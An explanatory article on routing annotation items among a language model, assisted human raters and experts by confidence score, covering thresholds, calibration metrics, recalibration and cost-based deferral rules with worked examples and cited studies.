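# Routing items among models, assisted raters and experts by confidence

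## What it means to route items by confidence

Confidence routing is a way to label a large collection when having experts label all of it would be too expensive. A model labels every item and gives each label a *confidence score*, a number that should rise with the chance that the label is right. The model's label stands if the score is high, and a person labels the item if it is low. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation at Facebook, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes this kind of selective review as the dominant way to combine models and people in text annotation with language models.

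An *item* is one thing that needs a label, such as a sentence to fact-check or a pair of chatbot answers to compare. A *tier* is one of the possible labellers, which here are the model, *assisted raters* (people without expert training in the task who work with help from an AI system) and experts. The *router* is the rule or trained model that decides which tier labels each item. To *defer* is to pass an item from the model to a person, or from any tier to a more expensive one.

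### Three sentences and three tiers

Suppose a company has 10,000 sentences written by its chatbot and wants to know which are false. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a real version of this task at Google DeepMind, with crowd workers and a fact-checking model that searches the web. The first two sentences below follow their examples. The third sentence is made up, as are the scores of the second and third.

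The price gap between the tiers makes routing worthwhile. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) paid between $0.03 and $7.90 per 1,000 items to classify texts with commercially hosted models, which is less than a cent per label even at the highest price. The crowd workers at DeepMind completed 13 to 25 sentences an hour, depending on the experiment.

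The easy sentence calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. The model splits it into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a sizeable part of what a person needs. It finds one source that says an adult needs 40 mg a day and another that says 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg, and it labels the sentence accurate with a confidence of 95%. The router compares that score with a *threshold*, the score above which the system accepts the model's label without human review. Jain and colleagues used 0.62. The strawberry sentence's score is well above this, so it becomes a *kept item*, one whose final label is the model's own. *Coverage* is the share of all items that the model keeps. At DeepMind it was 1,638 sentences out of 1,918, or 85%.

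The uncertain sentence, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," comes from an answer about why some lakes are green. The elements are phosphorus and nitrogen, which only the preceding sentence names. Suppose the model fails to make this connection on some of its attempts, and its confidence is 0.58 as a result. The router sends the sentence to an assisted rater, who sees the web pages and quotations the model collected, reads the chatbot's whole answer, and marks the sentence accurate.

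The hard sentence claims that cutting phosphorus alone is enough to stop algal blooms. The search turns up reputable studies on both sides, the model's confidence is 0.51, and the rater can't tell which studies deserve more weight, but a lake ecologist can. Either the rater gives up and passes the sentence to the ecologist, or the router uses a second, lower threshold to send the least certain items straight to an expert. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds in this way to divide items into three regions, although its middle tier is a slower reasoning model, not a person. The DeepMind raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", but the experiment had no expert tier and scored that answer as a mistake. In a system with three tiers, it would be a useful signal that the item needs an expert.

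Checking whether any of these final labels is right requires a *reference label* to compare it with, usually the verdict of experts or of several careful raters. DeepMind used the majority view of three people with training in fact-checking. "Accuracy" in this field nearly always means agreement with reference labels, even where those labels are wrong. The difference between the reference label and the truth can matter on contested material. Ibrahim and Zaki caution that their results concern agreement with benchmark labels for things like hate speech and political stance, on which trained annotators disagree.

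### Coverage against error

Lowering the threshold lets the model keep more items, which saves human work, but the extra items have lower scores, so more of the kept labels are wrong. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that a model is no use in practice if it answers almost everything but does so badly, or if it answers well but hardly ever.

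With invented numbers for the 10,000 sentences, the trade-off might look like this:

| Threshold | Kept items (coverage) | Wrong labels among them | Error on kept items | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,000 (40%) | 80 | 2.0% | 6,000 |
| 0.80 | 7,000 (70%) | 380 | 5.4% | 3,000 |
| 0.60 | 9,000 (90%) | 940 | 10.4% | 1,000 |

The error column makes the lower thresholds look better than they are, because it averages the doubtful items with the easy ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 keeps another 2,000 items, of which 560 are wrong, a rate of 28%. The sensible comparison is between that 28% and a person's error rate on the same 2,000 sentences.

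So the best threshold depends on how accurate the people are who label the items the model passes on. Suppose they get one sentence in five wrong, whichever sentences they receive. At a threshold of 0.95, they make 1,200 mistakes and the model makes 80, for a total of 1,280. The total falls to 980 at 0.80 and rises to 1,140 at 0.60. The strictest threshold therefore gives the most errors overall, even though the items the model keeps are most accurate there. If experts who get one sentence in twenty wrong do the labeling instead, the totals are 380, 530 and 990, and the strictest threshold is best.

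Evaluations often leave out human errors. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Wayfair that checks whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image. It divides the photographs among a cheap model, the same model with reasoning switched on, and human reviewers. The final labels were 82.8% accurate, against 68.0% and 69.3% for the two model settings alone. But the evaluation assumed that reviewers were always correct, and they handled 21.7% of the photographs. On the remaining photographs, the models' labels were about 78% accurate, which is still a real improvement on 69% but well below the reported 82.8%.

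The invented table also assumes *calibration*, which means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so 80% of the labels with 80% confidence are right. Real models differ widely in calibration, so the same threshold can correspond to very different accuracy from one model to another. Ibrahim and Zaki applied a threshold of 0.9 to a range of current models on 15 social-science tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the median task had 19% of its items above the threshold, and the median accuracy on those items was 95%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 86% of items were above the threshold and accuracy was 64%. Anyone setting a threshold therefore needs a *calibration set*, a sample of items with trusted labels, to measure how a particular model's confidence scores relate to its accuracy on a particular task.

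Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, had three language models sort sentences from a Korean corpus by whether they concern a company's environmental, social or governance record. The system accepted a label only if all three models agreed and their confidence passed a threshold. When the task was to judge relevance, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 raised coverage from 32.9% to 84.0% but reduced agreement with the experts' labels. This change of 0.20 cut the human work by about three quarters, from 67% of the sentences to 16%, which shows how tightly the models' scores were clustered.

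### From the reject option to language models

The idea is about half a century older than current labelling systems. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to answer, gave the optimal rule for refusing, and showed how to calculate the error rate from the way refusals vary with the rule. Mozannar and Sontag explain that this older approach assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal, while later work on *selective prediction* limits how often the model may refuse. Neither approach specifies who receives the refused items.

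In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) allowed for mistakes by the person who receives the items a model passes on, and called the new problem *learning to defer*. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the rare kind without pigment. Under the older rule of passing on uncertain items, the model should send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to the older problem when the person is equally reliable on every item, which we should not expect of people.

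In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) added the question of where to use the human time that a model frees, which they called algorithmic triage. They studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for damage from diabetes. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5%, and an algorithm working alone had an error rate of 4%. When the algorithm graded only some of the photographs and several doctors graded each of the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, but its error rate on a small group was far above its average. This unevenness is the best argument for routing even where the model is more accurate than people on average.

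Language models then supplied a cheap first tier for almost any task you can describe in words, without the need to train a classifier. They are not always the best first tier, since Ibrahim and Zaki found that task-trained classifiers with results published in 2023 still beat the best 2026 model without task-specific training on 9 of 17 tasks. Recent methods therefore handle several labellers at different prices. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a router that chooses among several cheap sources, each with its own cost per label, and sends the item to an expert when the chosen source is too uncertain.

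### Routing, assistance and averaging

There are three ways to combine a model with people, though discussions of "human-AI collaboration" often don't distinguish them. In routing, one tier alone decides each item. In assistance, a person decides every item that reaches them, with the model's output visible. In averaging, several labellers judge the same item independently and a rule, such as a majority vote, merges their answers. Jain and colleagues group routing and averaging as "hybridization" and treat assistance separately.

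Averaging, assistance and routing differ in cost because they need different amounts of human labour. Averaging requires every labeller to label every item, so it can raise accuracy but cannot save labour. Assistance still requires a person for each item, and only routing lets some items be labelled without one.

Under routing, the items the model keeps get no second judgement, so any errors in them go uncorrected. When several people label the same item, a majority can outvote one bad label. When a person sees a model's wrong suggestion, they may correct it or adopt it. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that annotators who see a language model's labels drift towards them and feel more confident, without working any faster.

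Practical systems combine routing, assistance and averaging. A router may send a sentence to the middle tier, where five assisted raters each label it and the majority label is used. Lee and Kim use agreement among three models to decide which items to keep, so their routing depends on a form of averaging. When a gain is reported, it helps to ask which of the three produced it.

### Savings and unseen errors

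Someone deciding whether to build such a system first needs to know how much money it saves after paying for the raters, the experts and the trusted labels needed to set the thresholds. Reports of large savings are common. Zeng and colleagues, for example, report cutting annotation cost by 78.5% on standard benchmarks. Whether a real project saves as much depends on the price of each tier and how many items are easy.

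The second is how many errors the system leaves unseen by people. A label is *confidently wrong* if it is mistaken but its score is above the threshold. Routine operation does not reveal these errors, because people see only the items with low scores. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may fail on an item: the item is ambiguous, or it is unlike anything in the training data. Most ordinary classifiers produce a score that reflects ambiguity but not novelty, so a novel item can pass with a high score.

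A whole task can go wrong in the same way. Ibrahim and Zaki used Jev, a commercial model built to return a calibrated probability for each possible label, to classify the empathy shown in conversations between people seeking and offering support. It gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, and it was wrong on 62% of those. A router with a threshold of 0.9 would have kept all of these items and sent the other 22% to people. Their corrections would not have revealed the errors in the kept items. Only an *audit*, in which people check a sample of the kept items, would have found them.

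## Where the confidence score comes from and how far it can be trusted

A router can only be as good as the score it compares with the threshold. The five common ways to get this score differ in price and in how much access to the model they need.

| Score | Model runs per item | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | The probabilities behind the model's output |
| Stated confidence | 1 | The model's text |
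| Agreement among samples | One per sample | The model's text |
| Simulated annotators | Usually up to 5 | The probabilities, plus examples labelled by people |
| Agreement between models | One per model | The text of every model |

### Five kinds of score

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for a single letter, A for accurate or B for inaccurate, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence score. For a label of several tokens, the usual method multiplies their probabilities, so tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Because this lowers the scores of longer labels simply for their length, a common correction takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, the square root of 0.72 is about 0.85. Sanz-Guerrero and von der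 Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that such choices affect the measured confidence even on simple multiple-choice questions.

Token probabilities cost nothing extra, but companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki got no usable probabilities from the 19 language models they reached through commercial interfaces. The remaining sources are models a team runs itself and *decision models*, the group of label-choosing models that includes Jev. Jev was also the cheapest commercially hosted model in the study. Buyers should check how a decision model's "confidence" is defined, though. The decision model Von reports the gap between its two highest probabilities as its confidence. By that measure, Von was the worst calibrated decision model in the study, but its highest probability was among the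 best calibrated.

Stated confidence works with any model, because the prompt simply asks for a number. Ibrahim and Zaki added one line requesting a confidence from 0 to 100. The answers bunched on a few round values between 70 and 95, which gives a router little basis for separating items, and DeepSeek V3.2 declined to estimate on 55% of items by answering with a negative number. The form of the question also matters. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number, which is the form a routing threshold needs.

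The third method runs the model several times on the same item and counts how often it gives the same label. If seven runs out of ten end in "accurate", the score is 0.7. DeepMind's fact-checking model got its score from a vote among 50 samples. Every sample takes more compute, and ten samples allow only a handful of different scores. A model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer every time and score 1.0. When the answers are free text, the method must first group them by meaning, and the spread across meanings is called *semantic entropy*. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tried this on comparisons of AI outputs and found it mostly no better than the two scores that take less compute.

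Their own method, *simulated annotators*, is meant for tasks on which people disagree, such as which of two chatbot answers is better. It prompts one model N times. Each prompt begins with K labelled examples that stand for a different human annotator, and the model then gives its probabilities for the new item. The method averages the N probabilities of each possible label and takes the highest average as the confidence:

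confidence(x) = max over labels y of (1/N) × Σⱼ p(y | x, examples of annotator j)

If the prompts pull the model towards different answers, the averages move closer together and the confidence drops.

The last method gives the item to several different models and measures how far they agree, as Lee and Kim did with three models and the Korean corpus. It catches errors that only one model makes but misses those the models share. Shared errors can be common, as in the empathy task described earlier, on which Jev was so often confidently wrong. By Ibrahim and Zaki's figures, Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash each labelled roughly 85% of the conversations as showing no attempt to explore the other person's feelings. They must therefore have agreed on that label for at least two thirds of the conversations, though it was right for only one third.

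### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two models label the same ten items, and both get the first seven right and the last three wrong. Only their scores differ.

| Item | Label | Model A's score | Model B's score | Accuracy if Model A keeps items down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 2 | right | 0.99 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 3 | right | 0.98 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 4 | right | 0.98 | 0.70 | 100% |
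| 5 | right | 0.97 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 6 | right | 0.97 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 7 | right | 0.96 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 8 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.70 | 88% |
| 9 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.70 | 78% |
| 10 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.70 | 70% |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, since its score is always 70% and 70% of its labels are correct. But a constant score is useless for routing, because any threshold keeps either all ten items or none. Model A is badly overconfident, with an average score of 96% and only seven of ten labels correct. Its three errors have the lowest scores, however, so a threshold of 95% keeps the seven correct labels and sends the errors to a person.

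Routing needs this ranking, but it needs calibration only when someone treats a score as the probability that an answer is correct. For example, a team that set Model A's threshold at 0.90 to get 90% accuracy would keep all ten items and get 70%.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far the scores are from being literally true. It sorts the items into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin. It then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the items:

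ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Model B's ECE is 0. All of Model A's scores fall in the top bin, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.96| = 0.26.

The *area under the accuracy-coverage curve* measures how well the scores rank the labels. The curve shows the accuracy for the item with the highest score, then for the top two, the top three, and so on. The last column of the table is this curve for Model A, and its average, 0.94, is the area. If the three errors had the highest scores, the area would be 0.37. Uninformative scores give an area equal to the model's overall accuracy, here 0.70, so the area means little unless you know the accuracy too. *AUROC*, which avoids this problem, is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1.0 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B, which is no better than a coin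 toss.

Real scores can also have similar ECE but different AUROC. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Token probability and stated confidence had almost the same ECE, 0.217 and 0.215, but AUROC was 0.64 for token probability and only 0.55 for stated confidence. Simulated annotators, with five prompts of five examples each, reduced ECE to 0.095 and raised AUROC to 0.72.

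The human examples may matter less than the method's name implies. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, ECE still fell to 0.113 and AUROC rose to 0.71. Most of the benefit on this dataset apparently came from averaging over varied prompts, which any team can do without collecting labels from individual annotators.

### Confident labels on social-science tasks

The decision-model study is the best recent test of whether a high score is enough reason to accept a label. In September 2026 Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev with the 19 language models on 18 tasks and 7,977 items. They registered their hypotheses in advance, used three tasks as a pilot, and used the other 15 for the main results.

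One hypothesis set a minimum standard for routing. On the median task, Jev had to be at least 85% accurate on items where its confidence was at least 0.9, and those items had to make up at least 15% of the total. They made up 38%, but Jev's accuracy on them was only 81.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 90%, which includes the 85% threshold, so the shortfall is not conclusive.

The differences between tasks are more worrying. Of the 14 tasks with any items above 0.9 confidence, six reached 85% accuracy on those items. On figurative language, the confident labels were 97.5% accurate. When the task was to predict whether a conversation would turn toxic, Jev gave 64% of the items a confidence above 0.9 and got 61% of those right, where random guessing would get 50%. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the confident labels are not accurate enough to keep unconditionally.

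The researchers also could not predict which tasks would have poor calibration. They expected it on features of Indian English dialect, but Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison. They therefore recommend a separate calibration set for each new thing a project wants to measure.

The study also shows calibration and ranking coming apart across current models. These are medians over the 15 tasks:

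| Model | ECE | Area under the curve | Coverage at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.783 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.766 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.775 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.759 | 76% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 0.801 | 71% | 74% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest area of any model in the study, although its ECE is more than three times that of Opus 5. Its poor accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 is mostly a reason to choose a stricter threshold. By contrast, a small open model trained to give calibrated answers had a lower ECE than Jev (0.128) but an area of only 0.505. Ibrahim and Zaki take this as a sign that its scores have almost no ranking value, though the model's low accuracy also reduces the area.

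ECE depends on the choice of bins. Sonnet 5's ECE doubles to 0.156 when the bins hold equal numbers of items instead of having equal widths, because its stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. Opus 5 does better than Jev with either type of bin.

An imperfect confidence score can still be useful for routing. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels with confidence scores above 0.8 and sent the other items to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This cost 56% as much as using Gemini alone, with median accuracy of 67.4% compared with Gemini's 67.8%.

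The scores did not pick up disagreement between people. One task, on politeness, had ratings from five annotators per item. The correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of those ratings was at most 0.14 in the six models tested, and the only significant correlations had the wrong sign, with confidence slightly higher where people disagreed more. A router using these scores would not send the contested items to people. Jung and colleagues report a better result for simulated annotators, where the items the system declined to judge tended to be ones people found subjective. No study here compares the two kinds of score on the same task, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the method.

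### Ordering human review by a judge's verdict

A router that only needs to rank items can do without a numerical score. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used a three-way verdict to decide which labels people should check first. FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and researchers use them to train and test language models. Two reviewers with a background in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, found errors in about 42% of the translations in each, and corrected them.

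The corrected items made it possible to test whether a model could have pointed reviewers to the errors. A model acting as judge saw each sentence with its formula and answered "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (unsure, or the sentence is ambiguous). After a "no" or a "?", it also proposed a new formula. People would review malformed outputs first, then "?", then "no", then "yes".

The verdicts separated the items well. Across three judge models and three datasets (one an error-free control), the resulting formula was right 93% of the time after a "yes", 51% after a "no" and 28% after a "?". With the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, about half of the FOLIO and MALLS items got a "yes", and more than 97% of those were right. The next table gives the share of items that people would have to review to make a whole dataset 90% accurate.

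| Starting point and order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Fresh translations by a model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma's verdicts and corrections, ordered by verdict | 20% | 5% |

The middle row shows that part of the saving, especially on MALLS, comes from better formulas and not from the order of review. The comparison also used simulated reviewers who never made mistakes, whereas the two real reviewers initially disagreed about the correctness of 9% of the FOLIO formulas. Brunello and colleagues chose the order after looking at the accuracy of each verdict on the same data, so it may work less well on a new dataset. They advise checking it on a small calibration set first.

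They also found that prompts telling Gemma to be suspicious of the formula produced a significantly worse ordering than neutral prompts. Reviewing the longest items first, on the theory that longer items are more difficult, did far worse than following the verdicts.

### Current reasoning models and the effect of training

Developers seldom publish the calibration results that someone building a router would want. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence therefore comes from outside tests, mostly of stated confidence.

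Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic questions from the American law school entrance test, and underconfident on easy science trivia.

To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues also asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die and to give the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true chance from official life tables. For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true chance was about 10%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on this task, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Because overconfidence rises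 with difficulty, a routing threshold that works on easy items will be too lenient when harder ones arrive.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with an honest confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only up to a point. Its score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

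Whether a router catches a model's error depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected 167 wrong answers from the models of six AI developers. The stated confidence was above 80 out of 100 for 72% of them, so a router with a threshold of 80 would not have sent those errors for review. Only 9% had a stated confidence below 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated.

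Some of this overconfidence comes from the training that follows the initial phase of learning to predict text. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This process doesn't reward the model for matching its probabilities to its accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measured an ECE of 14% to 20% in models with preference training, whereas models without it are typically well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) isolated the cause by training one small model, Qwen3-4B, with different methods on the same data. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce correct labels, gave well-calibrated confidence, while preference training and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

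Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a similar effect. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), whose data include content moderation, found that it raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident. The proposed explanation is that a model's sampled answers already give the final label a very high probability, so training has no well-calibrated answers to reinforce.

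Supervised fine-tuning can also make confidence less reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published every stage of training, made 63 confident errors before supervised fine-tuning and 258 after it. The results for Qwen3-4B and Tülu 3 probably differ because Qwen3-4B learned from labels for the tasks it was tested on, while Tülu 3 learned to follow instructions in general. The low ECEs of the three leading Claude models in Ibrahim and Zaki's study suggest that developers can avoid most of the damage, at least for stated confidence. Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that newer training rewards accurate self-assessment.

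### What recalibration on a labelled sample can repair

A team that can't retrain its model can still correct the scores. The simplest method, *temperature scaling*, fits one number, T, to a labelled sample. It converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%.

Ibrahim and Zaki fitted T on their three pilot tasks and applied it to the other 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fitted T was 3.2, which turns a stated 95% into about 72%, and its ECE fell from 0.233 to 0.076. Llama 4 Scout's ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.060. Opus 5 had little error to correct, and its ECE rose slightly, from 0.066 to 0.086.

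Dividing by T never changes which of two items has the higher score. In the ten-item example, Model A's errors would stay at the bottom of the ranking, and Model B would remain useless. If a team already chooses its threshold from a labelled sample of the same task, temperature scaling doesn't help, because the router will keep the same items at a different threshold.

Recalibration is more useful when one queue mixes scores from several tasks or models. For example, Jev's confident labels were 97.5% accurate on figurative language but 38% accurate on empathy. If one queue held both tasks, a single temperature T would leave their confident items with similarly high scores. A separate correction for each task would lower the empathy scores, so people would see those items before the figurative language ones.

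Even then, the correction cannot pick out the right labels within the empathy task, because Jev's scores there don't indicate which labels are right. The best it can do is give every item a score a little under 0.4, so the router keeps none of them. This would prevent many errors, but people would have to label the whole task.

Ranking items better requires a different score or more training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after it finished reasoning, with a penalty for overconfident errors. The model became uncertain on many items where it had been confidently wrong, though the size of the change varied between datasets. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a model explores too little during such training if it starts out using a narrow range of confidence values.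 Widening the range first with supervised fine-tuning improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks. Both methods change the model's weights, so a team can use them only on a model it can train.

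## The rule that assigns each item to a tier

Once a team has turned confidence scores into chances of error, it can compare the tiers in money. Each tier charges a price per label and has some chance of getting a particular item wrong, and a wrong label has a cost of its own. The best tier for an item is the one with the smallest sum:

cost of tier t on item x = price of a label from t + (chance that t is wrong on x) × (cost of an error)

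Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest a cost of this form for each expert a router can choose. The price and the weight on errors can differ between experts, which is useful if, say, customers forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's.

### A worked example

This example again uses 10,000 chatbot sentences, with invented figures. A label costs $0.001 from the model, $0.50 from an assisted rater and $10 from an expert, and each error costs $40. The table shows how often each tier is wrong and the resulting total cost.

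| Items | Share | Model | Assisted rater | Expert | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 1% wrong, $0.40 | 4% wrong, $2.10 | 1% wrong, $10.40 | Model |
| Medium | 15% | 30% wrong, $12.00 | 10% wrong, $4.50 | 3% wrong, $11.20 | Assisted rater |
| Hard | 5% | 45% wrong, $18.00 | 40% wrong, $16.50 | 5% wrong, $12.00 | Expert |

For a medium item, for example, the rater's sum is $0.50 + 10% × $40 = $4.50. Over the whole collection, the rule compares with using a single tier as follows:

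| Who labels | Labels, per item | Error rate | Labels plus errors, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $0.001 | 7.55% | $3.02 |
| Assisted raters alone | $0.50 | 6.70% | $3.18 |
| Experts alone | $10.00 | 1.50% | $10.60 |
| Each item's cheapest tier | $0.58 | 2.55% | $1.60 |

Routing leaves 255 errors among the 10,000 sentences, compared with 150 when experts label everything. All 105 extra errors are on medium items, where raters are wrong more often than experts. Having experts label those items too would cost another $14,250, or about $136 for each error avoided, which is more than the $40 an error costs.

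The example assumes that the router can tell the three groups apart, that experts have enough hours for every hard item, and that the error rates are right. If the model mislabels more of the easy items than the team expects, the labelling bill stays the same and the team doesn't notice the extra errors.

### Putting a price on an error

The cost of an error is usually the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define it as the most an organisation would pay to avoid one error, and estimate it for medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average malpractice payout. To estimate the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, they roughly assume that there is one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, and that one in 100 diagnoses is wrong. That gives a chance of 1 in 1,500 and a cost of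 about $333 per error. This covers only the hospital's legal bill, so an estimate that included the harm to the patient should be much larger.

The rule often needs only a rough estimate of the error cost. In the worked example, any error cost between about $27 and $136 gives the same assignment. For this reason, Zellinger and Thomson recommend trying a range of values.

A team with a fixed budget can use the rule without naming an error cost at all. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that the best router under a budget picks the option with the highest value of

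expected quality − λ × price

where λ is a number chosen so that the spending comes out at the budget. If quality means the chance of a correct label, this is the same rule with an error cost of 1/λ. So choosing a budget implicitly sets a price on errors, and it's worth working out what that price is.

Sometimes the budget falls between the costs of two assignments. In the example, sending the hard items to raters would lower the labelling cost to $0.10 per item, with an error rate of 4.3%. A team with $0.34 per item can't afford experts for all the hard items, but it can send a random half of them to experts and the rest to raters, for an error rate of about 3.4%. Dekoninck and colleagues show that this kind of random split between tied options is part of the optimal rule.

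### Chow's rule as a special case

Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper on pattern recognition, is what remains when there are only two options and deferring always costs the same. Measure everything in units of one error, so that an error costs 1 and deferring costs c. If p is the probability of the model's top label, keeping the label has an expected cost of 1 − p. Deferring is cheaper when c < 1 − p, which gives the rule:

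defer when p < 1 − c

With a perfect expert at $10 and errors at $40, c is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8 and true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Scores therefore only have to be accurate near the threshold.

On a yes-or-no question, the top label always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model keeps every item if c is 0.5 or more. For example, if an error costs less than $20, it is never worth paying an expert $10 to answer such a question.

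Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that in Chow's setting, whoever receives an item is assumed to be always right. If the recipient instead has a constant error rate, that rate is added to c. An expert with a 3% chance of being wrong on every item has c = 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28 and a threshold of 72%.

Ignoring the errors of a cheap tier does more harm. Assuming that a $0.50 rater is perfect makes c only 0.0125 and the threshold 98.75%. A router using that threshold would pay a rater with a 4% chance of error to label an item on which the model has a 3% chance of error.

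### Items that are hard for everyone

In practice, people's error rates vary from item to item, and they tend to rise on the same items that trouble the model. Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the best rule for this case. With c now standing only for the extra price of the second labeller, the router should defer when

(chance that the second labeller is right) − (chance that the model is right) > c

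The left-hand side is the gain from deferring. Routing by confidence alone is best only if confidence ranks the items in the same order as the gain does.

The worked example does not meet this condition. The model's confidence is lower on hard sentences than on medium ones, but raters are only 5 percentage points more accurate than the model on hard sentences, compared with 20 on medium ones. With no experts and a budget of 500 rater labels, a router that starts with the lowest-confidence sentences would send raters the 500 hard ones and avoid 25 errors. Sending raters 500 medium sentences instead would avoid 100.

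Zellinger and Thomson give a formula for the effect on the overall error rate. Written for a model and a rater, it is:

error rate = (error rate if the same number of items were deferred at random) − Cov(deferred, model wrong) + Cov(deferred, rater wrong)

The covariances measure how far each labeller's errors are concentrated among the deferred items. In the example, if raters took a random set of items equal in number to the medium and hard ones, the error rate would be 7.38%. Giving them the medium and hard items instead lowers the rate by 5.24 points, because the model is often wrong on those items. But the raters are also worse than usual on them, which raises the rate by 2.16 points, to 4.30%. With experts in place of raters, that increase is only 0.40 points.

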